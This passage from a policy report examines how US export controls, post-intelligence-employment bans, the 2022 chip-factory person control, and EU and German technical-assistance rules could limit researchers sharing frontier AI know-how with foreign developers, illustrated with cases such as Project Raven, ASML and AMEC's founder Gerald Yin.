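In Raven, the State Department had to connect the men's work to a listed system. In July 2024, the department proposed a rule that would remove this step for two kinds of help, covering them "regardless of whether a defense article is involved" (U.S. Department of State, 2024).

The first is intelligence assistance, which is paid help, including training and consulting, that creates, supports or improves the intelligence activities of a foreign government or force, or of anyone acting for it. Payment could include gifts or political favours. The second is military assistance, which is help with organising armed forces, planning their operations or improving their capabilities. It would replace the existing rule on military training and would cover unpaid help as well.

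The department argued that advice can help a foreign government as much as equipment can, and destabilise a region as much as a weapons shipment can. It expected few new licence applications, because people who give such help usually provide a defense article too. The Commerce Department published a companion proposal on its own powers over US persons.

Both new categories exempt training and advice made up entirely of general science, mathematics or engineering that schools and universities commonly teach. An American could teach a foreign intelligence agency a standard course on machine learning, but advice drawn from years of training frontier models would probably not qualify for the exemption. The intelligence assistance category also exempts ordinary business IT.

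Under this proposal, an American paid by a foreign spy agency to improve its image-analysis models would need a licence even if none of the software was on the Munitions List. The proposal would still not cover work for an independent commercial laboratory, unless the laboratory was acting for a foreign government or force and the help served military or intelligence purposes.

Critics objected mainly to the breadth of the wording. ArentFox Schiff called the intelligence category "shockingly broad" and said the department had not defined "intelligence activities", a serious gap when AI and large datasets are changing what intelligence work involves. The firm asked whether AI counts as a "business sector", since the exception for IT services excludes work specific to one sector. It also noted that the new control would not cover an American who helped Russian or Iranian intelligence for free.

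NDIA, a defense industry trade association, warned that companies might need a licence for a routine marketing briefing on how their products could strengthen a foreign military. AUECO, which represents university export control officers, welcomed parts of the proposal but found it unclear on teaching and research. Other companies feared longer waits for licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025).

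The department aimed to finish the rule by September 2025 and then by December, but in June 2026 the eCFR still carried the old definition. The delay is not unusual. Stagg (2025), in *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes*, lists earlier attempts to revise the definition in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Officials have spent fifteen years trying to describe expert help more precisely, even though they already had a list of weapons to work from.

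### Limits based on a past job

Congress has taken a different approach to people who leave American intelligence agencies. The restrictions depend on a person's former job, whether or not the new work is linked to a listed weapon. FAS's *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* describes a 2014 law that only required former intelligence staff to report work for foreign governments, for up to two years after leaving. Congress made the law much stricter during 2022, beginning six months after the Raven settlement.

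The current version, section 3073a in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, applies to people whose posts gave them access to especially sensitive information. The head of each agency decides which posts qualify, and contractors and military personnel can hold them. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for or advise a foreign government, or a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances, on matters of national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

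The agency head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time, if this will not harm national security. Even when no ban applies, former staff must report any such work when they accept it and every year afterwards, with no end date. Staff in these posts must sign an agreement to report this work as a condition of employment. Breaking a ban or deliberately failing to report can bring up to five years in prison.

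These restrictions would have only partly covered Project Raven. Adams joined CyberPoint in 2010 and Baier in 2012, so the 30 months would have run out before either moved to DarkMatter. The UAE is also not one of the six listed countries. The law might have required waivers for their move to CyberPoint and annual reports after that. It would not have applied to Gericke, who had not worked in intelligence. ITAR covered all three, at least while they were American citizens.

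A big advantage of the past-job approach for AI is that officials would not have to define frontier know-how well enough to judge each piece of advice. They could identify the posts that give people access to unpublished training methods and restrict what anyone who has held one may do next. A joint international project could put these terms in its employment contracts for researchers of any nationality. The yearly reports would then show where former staff had gone, provided they told the truth.

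Timing would be harder to get right. Congress applied the 2022 restrictions only to people who held sensitive posts on or after certain dates, and staff were notified while still in the job. If an AI law followed the same pattern, researchers who left their firms before it took effect would be free to join foreign programs. Those who turned down a place in the joint project would not be bound by its contract. Governments would therefore have to put the terms in place at private laboratories before barring those laboratories from frontier work.

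The intelligence law also applies only to work for foreign governments and the companies they control or largely finance, so a researcher who joined a covert program with private backers would not break it.

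## What may Americans already not do for foreign AI developers?

An American can usually take a job training models for a foreign AI company, even a Chinese one, without asking the government. ITAR covers the work only if it involves a listed weapon or intelligence system, or the training of foreign forces. No American regulation requires a licence for work merely because it uses skill in training frontier models. The government has mostly tried to slow foreign developers by withholding equipment. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that American controls had concentrated on AI hardware, and that those on AI software covered only a few niche products.

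The main exception is section 744.6 of the EAR, which requires US persons to get a licence before they "support" certain foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services. In May 2025, BIS announced that helping to train an AI model could count as support.

### What section 744.6 covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the rule in 1991 to stop Americans from contributing to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It applies even when the help involves no American goods or technology and the foreign client isn't on a restricted list, according to the bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

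Much of the definition of support concerns people who move foreign-made goods from one foreign buyer to another. But the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* also counts performing "any contract, service, or employment" that a person knows "may assist or benefit" one of the listed activities or clients. A salaried job is therefore enough, and officials do not have to show that an engineer passed on particular information or that her help made a difference. The definition also includes financing and negotiating, so it could apply to an American recruiter who hires engineers for a foreign weapons program.

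| What the work may help | Where | How BIS decides on a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except a list made up mostly of allies | Refuses if the help would be material |
| Missiles | Certain countries, including China | Refuses if the help would be material |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere | Refuses if the help would be material |
| Whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients | Countries outside the Australia Group, an export-control club | Refuses if the help would be material |
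| Military intelligence | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria | Presumes that it will refuse |

AI work could fall under any of these headings. An American might train a model to design toxins for a weapons program, or to steer a drone. BIS counts a drone as a missile if it can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military intelligence narrowly, as the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names one such organisation, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, and adds that there may be others. An American who knows that a job may benefit such an organisation needs a licence, even for routine work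 such as improving a model that summarises documents.

The rule does not apply when another department already requires permission. Someone whose work is a defense service under ITAR applies to the State Department for a licence and does not need a second one from BIS.

It is less clear whether the rule covers help based only on published research. In its 2024 proposal, BIS described a longstanding policy of excluding activities related to published information, university teaching or fundamental research. The current regulation has such an exclusion for chip-making, but not for weapons programs or military intelligence. An American who taught published training methods to a Chinese military intelligence unit would therefore be relying on BIS's description of its own policy.

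### Licence requirements by letter

BIS can also tell people individually that they need a licence because their activity could support one of the listed ends. An official can do this orally if a signed notice follows within two working days. In 2022, BIS used the same power, through a public notice, to restrict American help to Chinese chip factories.

Without a new statute, BIS could in principle write to every American who leaves a frontier laboratory and require them to get a licence before working for particular foreign developers. The letters would have to be based on a possible link to the weapons or military intelligence in the table, and a foreign laboratory's plan to build a very capable model would not be enough. But BIS has already interpreted this link loosely, when it justified the chip notice by saying the work could support weapons of mass destruction. It could make a similar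 argument about frontier AI, though nobody knows whether a court would accept it.

### What counts as knowledge

Without a notice, the rule depends on what the person knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS infers this awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out. For example, an engineer who sees a military intelligence bureau on a customer list cannot protect herself by refusing to read the contract.

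BIS applied a similar standard to Cadence Design Systems, an American seller of chip-design software. Cadence had supplied a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on a restricted list. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this because it knew of circumstances that should have led it to investigate further. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and its penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

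A company with a legal department and years of sales records is easier to hold to this standard than one employee. A researcher may see only the model she is training, while a sales team elsewhere deals with the customers. An employer who wanted American help with a military intelligence project could hide the client's identity from the Americans, and those with no reason for suspicion would not be breaking the rule.

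### The May 2025 policy statement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (13 May 2025) explains how these rules apply to AI. Most of the statement concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent them out. But it also covers US persons who provide support or perform "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist the training of AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

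An earlier sentence limits that passage, which would otherwise cover every American who trains models for a Chinese company. Each listed activity may need a licence if the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or a program for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial work does not meet this condition, even if the employer is based in Beijing and the model is among the best in the world.

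The condition is easy to miss. The law firm Crowell & Moring included it in the detailed explanation in its client note but left it out of the key points at the top. Those key points suggest that knowing the model is for a Chinese company would be enough. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) gives the condition before listing the activities. A careless summary might lead cautious Americans to turn down lawful work, and might let less cautious ones later use the confusion as a defence.

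The regulation and the policy statement also differ slightly in what a person must know before needing a licence. Section 744.6 requires only knowledge that the work "may assist or benefit" a military intelligence organisation. Suppose a researcher is training a model that a Chinese company plans to publish for anyone to download. She could guess that military intelligence officers will be among the users, so on a literal reading she might already need a licence. BIS's policy statement is narrower and refers to knowledge that the model "will be used" for military intelligence purposes. This is more practical, because the literal reading could require a licence for almost any work on a freely available model. But the statement is only the agency's interpretation, and BIS could revise it without going through Congress.

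BIS also warned foreign companies that it could add them to its Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if they had broken no American rule. Americans need a licence to supply specified items to foreign organisations on the list. This gives BIS some influence over a foreign laboratory that depends on American chips or software, even when BIS has no case against the Americans who work there.

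### Civilian spy agencies

The rule leaves out civilian intelligence agencies because Congress originally did. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed the president to control what US persons do for foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added those services to section 744.6 in January 2021. The wording did not cover China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. In December 2022 Congress extended the law to foreign military, security and intelligence services generally.

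BIS has not yet put that extension into force. In July 2024, alongside the State Department's proposal on defense services, it proposed requiring licences for Americans who support certain foreign armed forces, military production, or military or civilian intelligence agencies. A separate proposal covered security services. The drafts would have exempted clerical help, routine shipping and work for the US government. An American would have needed a licence to train a model for the Ministry of State Security, but not to work for an ordinary commercial developer.

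Two years later, on 25 August 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, and four other members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary to finish the rules. In their letter (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026), they complained that foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire consultants in the United States and buy advanced American AI. They also wanted to replace the proposed lists of restricted countries with a list of trusted ones, so that Americans would need a licence to work for the intelligence and security agencies of any country not on it. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026).

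ITAR requires permission for weapons work and military training, so the lawmakers overstated one point when they wrote that American companies could still legally provide support services to military customers in China. Their main complaint holds, because ITAR does not cover most general work on AI models.

BIS does not appear to have issued final rules by early December 2026. Its main AI rule that autumn took effect on 19 November and concerned chips and remote access to them. Until then, BIS had followed a 2009 opinion and let data centres rent computing power to customers it would not have allowed to receive the chips themselves, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

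In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed a rule to expand restrictions on American investment in AI and other technologies in China, Russia and several other countries (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press). The rule would apply to investments of more than $50,000 and exclude ordinary stock purchases. An American could therefore face tighter limits on investing in a Chinese AI company than on working for it, although a leading researcher's labour may be worth far more to the company than $50,000.

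### A job offer in Singapore

Suppose an American citizen leaves a frontier laboratory in San Francisco, and a Chinese technology company offers her a job training models at its Singapore office. She would still be a US person there, and BIS would treat her employer as Chinese because it goes by where a company has its headquarters. Whether she needs a licence depends mainly on the customer.

**A commercial chatbot.** If the model is for shoppers and office workers, she does not need a licence under section 744.6 to take the job. She can use her general skills and anything she learned from published papers. Trade-secret law still protects her old employer's unpublished methods, and some technical information needs an export licence. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for sending advanced computing items, and related software and technology, to Singapore, according to Morrison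 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exception for companies with American headquarters would not cover her new employer. She should therefore not explain the unpublished design of an advanced American chip to her colleagues.

Her employer's hardware could cause her more legal trouble than her advice. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported or made in violation of the rules. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would presume such a violation for Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The company could rebut this presumption, but Crowell & Moring expected that to be difficult. If the office trains its chatbot on those chips, or on American chips that she knows it has smuggled, she could break the law even if her work is entirely civilian.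 This rule still controls items, but in practice it could deter a careful American from working in some Chinese laboratories.

**A military intelligence customer.** Suppose she learns that the company has agreed to adapt the model for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. She needs a licence before doing anything she knows may help with that contract, and BIS would probably refuse it. Moving to the chatbot team might not remove the need for a licence if both products run on the same model and she helps to train it. If she learns about the contract six months into the job, she has to stop any work she knows may help with it until she has a licence.

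The answer changes if the customer is an army logistics unit. Section 744.6 does not currently cover ordinary military customers. The separate military end-user rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, applies to exports of goods, software and technology. She would still have to check whether the work was a defense service under ITAR, for example because it included training soldiers.

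A company's place on the Entity List does not by itself make it illegal for an American to work there. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* describes the list as a limit on sending specified goods, software or technology. For many listed companies, the limit covers all American technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even if it is on no control list. An employee who described an unpublished training method from her old laboratory could therefore be exporting technology without a licence, but she would not be if she used only her general skill and published research.

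The restrictions apply directly to the office if it is a branch of the listed company, but generally not if it is a separate Singapore subsidiary that BIS has not listed, unless she knows that the technology will go on to the parent. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it during trade talks with China. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

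She should also check the Treasury Department's sanctions list, which is much stricter. Americans generally may not work for, or provide other services to, a company whose assets the Treasury has blocked.

Finally, suppose the customer is the Ministry of State Security. Section 744.6 does not require a licence for her work, because the ministry is a civilian agency and BIS has not implemented the 2022 extension. She could still break other laws. If she built a system specially designed for intelligence work, she could be providing a defense service, as the Raven defendants did. If she had held a sensitive post in an American intelligence agency, the law on former intelligence staff would bar her from the job unless she had a waiver. But if she had always worked in private industry and was only improving a general-purpose model, no export rule would clearly bar the work.

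### Researchers who have moved

Chinese companies have been hiring from American AI laboratories for more than a decade. In 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a British-American computer scientist who had helped found the Google Brain research team. He ran Baidu's AI research, partly from an office in Silicon Valley, until 2017. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

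Wu and Yao both earned their first degrees in China and their doctorates in the United States, but this does not show whether either was a US person when he left. Section 744.6 would still have applied to a citizen or permanent resident in China, but not to someone who had been on a temporary visa. Either way, a commercial job at ByteDance or Tencent would not by itself have required a licence.

There appears to be no public case in which the government used section 744.6 to punish an individual for AI work. The best-known criminal case against an AI worker is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and Google software engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors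 could show the jury records of his copying, but sharing know-how would not have left such records.

The main BIS penalties of 2025 and early 2026 were also for exports. Besides the Cadence case, Miller & Chevalier describes a settlement of about $252 million with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment, and a $36 million penalty against the German company Bosch over sensors and software that ended up with Huawei. BIS has asked Congress for another $215 million for fiscal year 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

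## What happened when the US barred its citizens from helping Chinese chip factories?

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced that US persons would need a licence for certain work that helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. No other control on people has come as close to covering know-how about advanced computing. It is an imperfect test of such controls because the same document also restricted sales of chip-making equipment to those factories, and because the clause on US persons covered less know-how than the headlines suggested.

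### What the rule forbade

Until then, US persons mostly needed a licence only if they knew that their work would help a weapons program or a military intelligence service. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials argued that this test worked badly in China, because the government there combines civilian and military industry and outsiders often cannot tell who will use a chip. They replaced it with a test of what the factory makes. A plant counted as advanced if it produced any of these:

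- processors made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with three-dimensional transistors
- NAND memory, the kind used for storage, with at least 128 layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, made with an 18-nanometre process or a finer one

US persons needed a licence to ship items to an advanced Chinese chip plant, to "facilitate" a shipment, or to service equipment there. The clause applied to items outside the Export Administration Regulations, such as a European machine with little American content, because other parts of the rule already covered American machines. An American technician needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine at an advanced plant in Wuhan, but a Dutch colleague did not. US persons who could not find out whether a plant was advanced still needed a licence for many kinds of equipment and materials.

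BIS said it would normally refuse applications unless the plant belonged to a company based in the United States or an allied country. It expected the main part of the clause to add five applications a year, out of about 1,700 for the whole rule. Goods already on their way to a port on 7 October could still be shipped out for a month, but the clause on US persons took effect after five days.

### The first weeks

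The best-documented response came from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. By 12 October it had emailed its American staff. According to eeNews Europe, which quoted the memo, ASML told US citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States to stop serving any customer in China until further notice. The instruction went further than the rule, which covered only advanced plants, because ASML was still working out which plants those were. Koc (2022) reported that the company confirmed the email was genuine and called the measures precautionary.

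The three big American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, also began or prepared to withdraw employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to unnamed people quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Asia Times, citing a Taiwanese website, reported that American engineers from the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron were leaving Chinese plants too.

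ASML's memo is better evidence about the person control than the American firms' withdrawals are. Lam's engineers mostly service Lam's machines. Once the item controls had cut off parts and software for those machines, they would have had little to do at YMTC, whatever their citizenship.

Some Chinese companies told their American staff to stop work. Naura, a maker of chip equipment, gave this order to its American engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work*. Evertiq wrote that, according to the research firm IDTechEx, Americans at YMTC and several other chip companies had reportedly resigned one after another. Many of these accounts are second-hand, and none gives the total number of people who left.

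Journalists tried to count how many people the rule might affect. The Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior posts in the filings and websites of 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong in *What about US export controls*. Fortune (2022) reported that Nikkei Asia put the number of executives and other professionals with US citizenship in the hundreds. Cao found in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several of the executives had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before moving back to China.

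### How Commerce narrowed the rule

On 28 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that the clause covered people who authorise deliveries to advanced plants, make those deliveries, or service the equipment. It did not normally cover clerical staff who arrange the shipping. It also excluded development and production work not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items.

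That last exclusion matters most for know-how. For example, an American engineer at a Chinese plant might help her colleagues work out why too many of their chips are faulty. Although this is production work, she is not delivering or repairing a machine, so on BIS's reading she would not need a licence under this clause. However, BIS warned a year later that she might still need an export licence to share controlled technology she had acquired in the United States.

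The guidance came more than two weeks after the clause took effect. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts* that the guidance would have been useful on 7 October, or at least by 12 October. By the time it appeared, companies had already withdrawn staff, and some employees had reportedly resigned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) rewrote the clause a year later. From 17 November 2023, it exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, unless the employer was majority-owned by a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. One commenter had pointed out that no ally had placed a similar restriction on its own citizens. BIS said it did not want to discourage firms from employing Americans in work that allied governments controlled or might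 later control. It also exempted the servicing of certain advanced equipment at older plants. BIS said it regretted that companies had stopped activities that the 2022 rule had never restricted.

| What a US person does for an advanced Chinese plant | October 2022 | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs a Dutch machine as an ASML employee | Licence needed | No licence under this clause |
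| Repairs the same machine as the plant's own employee | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Prepares shipping papers for the machine | Unclear until 28 October, then no licence | No licence |
| Gives advice on production without supplying or servicing anything | Unclear until 28 October, then no licence under this clause | No licence under this clause |

The revised clause therefore applies mainly to Americans who work for Chinese companies. BIS also extended it to the other countries under a US arms embargo. The bottom row of the table shows a problem for an AI rule. Most of what a frontier researcher could offer a foreign laboratory is advice, which a clause written around equipment would not cover.

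### How people and firms adapted

The simplest response for a multinational company was to give the work to people who were not US persons. BIS advised that US persons at such companies could comply by "excluding themselves" from restricted activities. ASML's chief financial officer said in October 2022 that the company could keep shipping less advanced machines to China from Europe, and ASML expected the American measures to indirectly affect about 5 percent of its order backlog, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

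Non-American technicians seem to have kept servicing machines in China long after the 2022 clause. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 American officials were urging the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before Dutch export controls began that January. The officials would have had little reason to ask if the clause had already ended that work.

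Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, both naturalised US citizens, resigned "for personal reasons" from the board of AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes etching machines (which carve circuits into silicon). Huang left the company, but Du stayed as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, according to the South China Morning Post. A Chinese citizen resigned from the board along with them, so the American rule may not explain every departure.

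Two more US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later gave up key technical posts but stayed at AMEC, which did not disclose their new roles. The Tom's Hardware article *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* attributed their moves to the American rules, although they too cited personal reasons. A new role can keep someone away from restricted shipments, but colleagues can still ask them for advice.

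Pandaily reported that one lawyer thought Chinese-Americans could avoid the rule by changing their duties or giving up their US citizenship. Industry executives replied that few could renounce it overnight, because many had families and assets in the United States.

### Gerald Yin's change of nationality

The best-known person to change nationality is AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin. He was born in Beijing in 1944, worked in Silicon Valley for two decades, became an American citizen and started AMEC in 2004. The company's 2022 annual report listed him as a US citizen, the 2023 report left out his nationality, and the 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese. AMEC gave no reason for the change (zhangxinyue, 2025).

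In January 2026, AMEC (中微公司 in Chinese) confirmed that Yin had gone back from a foreign nationality to Chinese nationality. The confirmation appeared in a notice of planned share sales, 中微公司's *董事、高级管理人员减持股份计划公告* (2026). Yin was still chairman and general manager, and planned to sell up to 290,000 shares, or 0.046 percent of the company, to deal with related taxes. He chaired the shareholders' meeting on 23 April 2026, according to the company's record of the meeting, 中微公司's *2025年年度股东会决议公告* (2026).

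The press reports are therefore right that Yin changed nationality and kept running the company. His motive is less certain. An AI-generated summary in Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) links his decision to the 2022 rule. The timing fits, but the share-sale notice mentions only his nationality and taxes.

Yin also seems to have led AMEC for some time while he was American and subject to the rule. He could have done this lawfully by leaving restricted deliveries to colleagues who were not US persons, or by getting a licence. The filings do not show whether he did either.

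As with Daniel Gericke in the Raven case, the American government lost this legal control over Yin when he changed nationality, and AMEC kept his experience. But Yin was unusual because he had founded a successful company in the country where he was born. A researcher with children at school in California would find it much harder to do the same.

### Did the rule slow Chinese chip-making?

The clause probably disrupted some Chinese plants in October 2022. Chip factories run day and night, and eeNews Europe predicted that output would suffer when the engineers who keep the printing machines working left. The financial figures from the time do not measure output. Whalen reports in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales in one quarter, but that figure covers all the export restrictions, including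 those on equipment.

It would be hard to separate the effects of the two controls even with good production data. BIS used the same chip thresholds for both, so they affected the same factories in the same week. To isolate the effect of the person control, a researcher would need a plant that lost its American staff but could still buy American machines. The rule left few such plants among Chinese-owned firms.

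China has kept making chips since then. By May 2025, Huawei's Ascend AI chips were important enough for BIS to warn companies around the world against using them. According to Caixin's summary, AMEC's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 5 billion yuan, 43.9 percent more than a year earlier, and it had delivered more than 6,800 machines by that June. According to the same summary, Yin said the company had reached "basic autonomy" in the summer of 2024, although Chinese technology still lagged behind foreign technology in quality.

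AMEC, a leading Chinese equipment maker, grew while several of its American experts were moving to other posts or changing nationality. This does not prove that the person control failed, because the equipment restrictions gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. AMEC may have gained more from losing its American competitors than it lost when its American staff changed roles.

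No individual is widely known to have been prosecuted for breaking the chip clause, though the government may have opened cases or sent warnings without publicity. The fast compliance in 2022 came mainly from employers. ASML, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had lawyers to read the rule and large American businesses to protect, and they acted within days. AMEC, whose business was mainly in China, kept most of its American staff. An AI rule would probably get similarly fast compliance from foreign companies that depend on the American market.

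## Do other countries and treaties bind citizens in the same way?

An American rule on AI know-how would miss most of the world's leading AI researchers. The best recent figures come from The Economist, which sampled 600 papers at random from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, the field's largest and most prestigious, and traced where their almost 4,000 authors had studied and worked. About 37 percent worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

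### How many researchers a US-only rule would reach

These figures do not include citizenship, so analysts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough substitute. In 2025, 51 percent of authors had earned their first degree in China and 12 percent in the United States, compared with 29 and 20 percent in 2019. Even at American institutions, as many authors had a first degree from China as from the United States, about 35 percent each.

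A US-only rule would cover about a third of the sample, plus the few Americans who work elsewhere, if every author at an American organisation were a US person. It would cover about an eighth if it applied only to those with an American first degree. The true share is probably between these figures, because many researchers who came as students have since become permanent residents or citizens.

The sample imperfectly represents the people who build frontier models. Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. A US-only rule would therefore probably reach a larger share of the people who have trained frontier models than of NeurIPS presenters. Counts of the wider field also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country,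 whereas The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* finds more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined.

Most Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 NeurIPS authors who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Even one departure can matter more than its small share of the total suggests. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

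Chinese laboratories also depend less and less on people an American rule could cover. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that over half of the 356 people who wrote seven main papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek had never had an affiliation outside China. An American rule could help keep the knowledge of American laboratories from spreading, but other governments, above all China's, would have to bind everyone else.

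### The European Union binds residents

The EU's dual-use regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) defines technical assistance in a way that covers know-how. The definition includes advice, training and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills", whether by email, by telephone or in person.

The regulation depends on where people live, though, not their nationality. It covers anyone who gives help from the EU to somewhere outside it, and EU residents who give help while travelling. A French engineer living in Lyon is covered when she advises a client in Shenzhen, and so is her Chinese colleague in the same office. If the French engineer settles in Shenzhen, she is no longer an EU resident, and Article 8, which covers technical assistance, no longer applies to her work there. An American who made the same move would still be a US person.

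Article 8 also covers only help with items on the EU's control list, and only for certain uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- making or maintaining military equipment in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military equipment that someone exported from the EU illegally

If officials tell the engineer that her help may serve one of these uses, she needs authorisation. If she already knows it will, she must notify them, and they decide whether she needs authorisation. She needs no authorisation to pass on public information or basic scientific research, or to help clients in a short list of allied countries.

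An EU resident could therefore train a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company without breaking Article 8. Even military work in China might fall outside it, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration that does not clearly meet the regulation's definition of an embargo.

Member states may go further by controlling help with unlisted items once officials have warned the helper. They may also require authorisation when the helper merely has grounds for suspicion. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), only seven of the 27 had used the first option by May 2026: Belgium (in Flanders only), Croatia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. All except the Netherlands had also used the second. The Dutch instead ban technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction outright.

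France and Germany had used neither option. A researcher's duties can therefore change when she moves from Paris to Milan, and a private laboratory could consider this when choosing where to put its European office.

### Germany binds citizens as well

Germany's answer to the EU is misleading because Germany's national rules go beyond Article 8. The *Aussenwirtschaftsverordnung (AWV)* (2024), the country's foreign trade ordinance, covers technical support outside the EU "by a German or a resident", so it still applies to a German who settled in Shenzhen ten years ago.

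Germany's procedure resembles the EU's. A German needs a licence once BAFA, the export control office, tells him that his help is meant for weapons of mass destruction, for missiles that can carry them, or for military use in an embargoed country. If he finds this out himself, he must tell BAFA and wait for its decision. Separate sections cover help with nuclear plants in certain countries and with some surveillance technology. The help does not have to concern an item on a control list.

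The ordinance also has a version of the deemed-export rule. Residents may need a licence to help certain foreigners inside Germany, including people whose stay there is limited to five years or less.

German law leaves a large gap for know-how. *Restrictions on the movement of services (technical assistance)*, a guide from the German customs service, explains that spoken help counts as technical assistance. But the main weapons and military sections of the ordinance exempt spoken help given abroad unless it concerns technology on the German export list. A German who explained to a foreign weapons team in conversation why its AI model was failing to train might need no licence if he kept to unlisted technology, but he could need one to send the same advice by email. Legislators copying the German rule for AI would have to drop this exemption to close the gap.

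Germany's foreign trade act, the *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG)* (2013), sets a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine for giving controlled support without a licence. The minimum is a year in prison if the person does it for gain. Negligence can bring an administrative fine of up to €500,000. One clause applies the act to German nationals abroad, whatever the local law. That clause does not cover foreigners who live in Germany, although they also need licences for work abroad.

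One German case suggests that a warning letter can be effective even after equipment has been exported. In March 2008 BAFA warned a businessman that an Iranian customer was suspected of buying for Iran's missile program. A furnace had already gone to Iran but was not yet working, and the supplier stopped giving the technical support it needed. A planned resale of the furnace to an organisation in the missile program fell through.

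### The UK order

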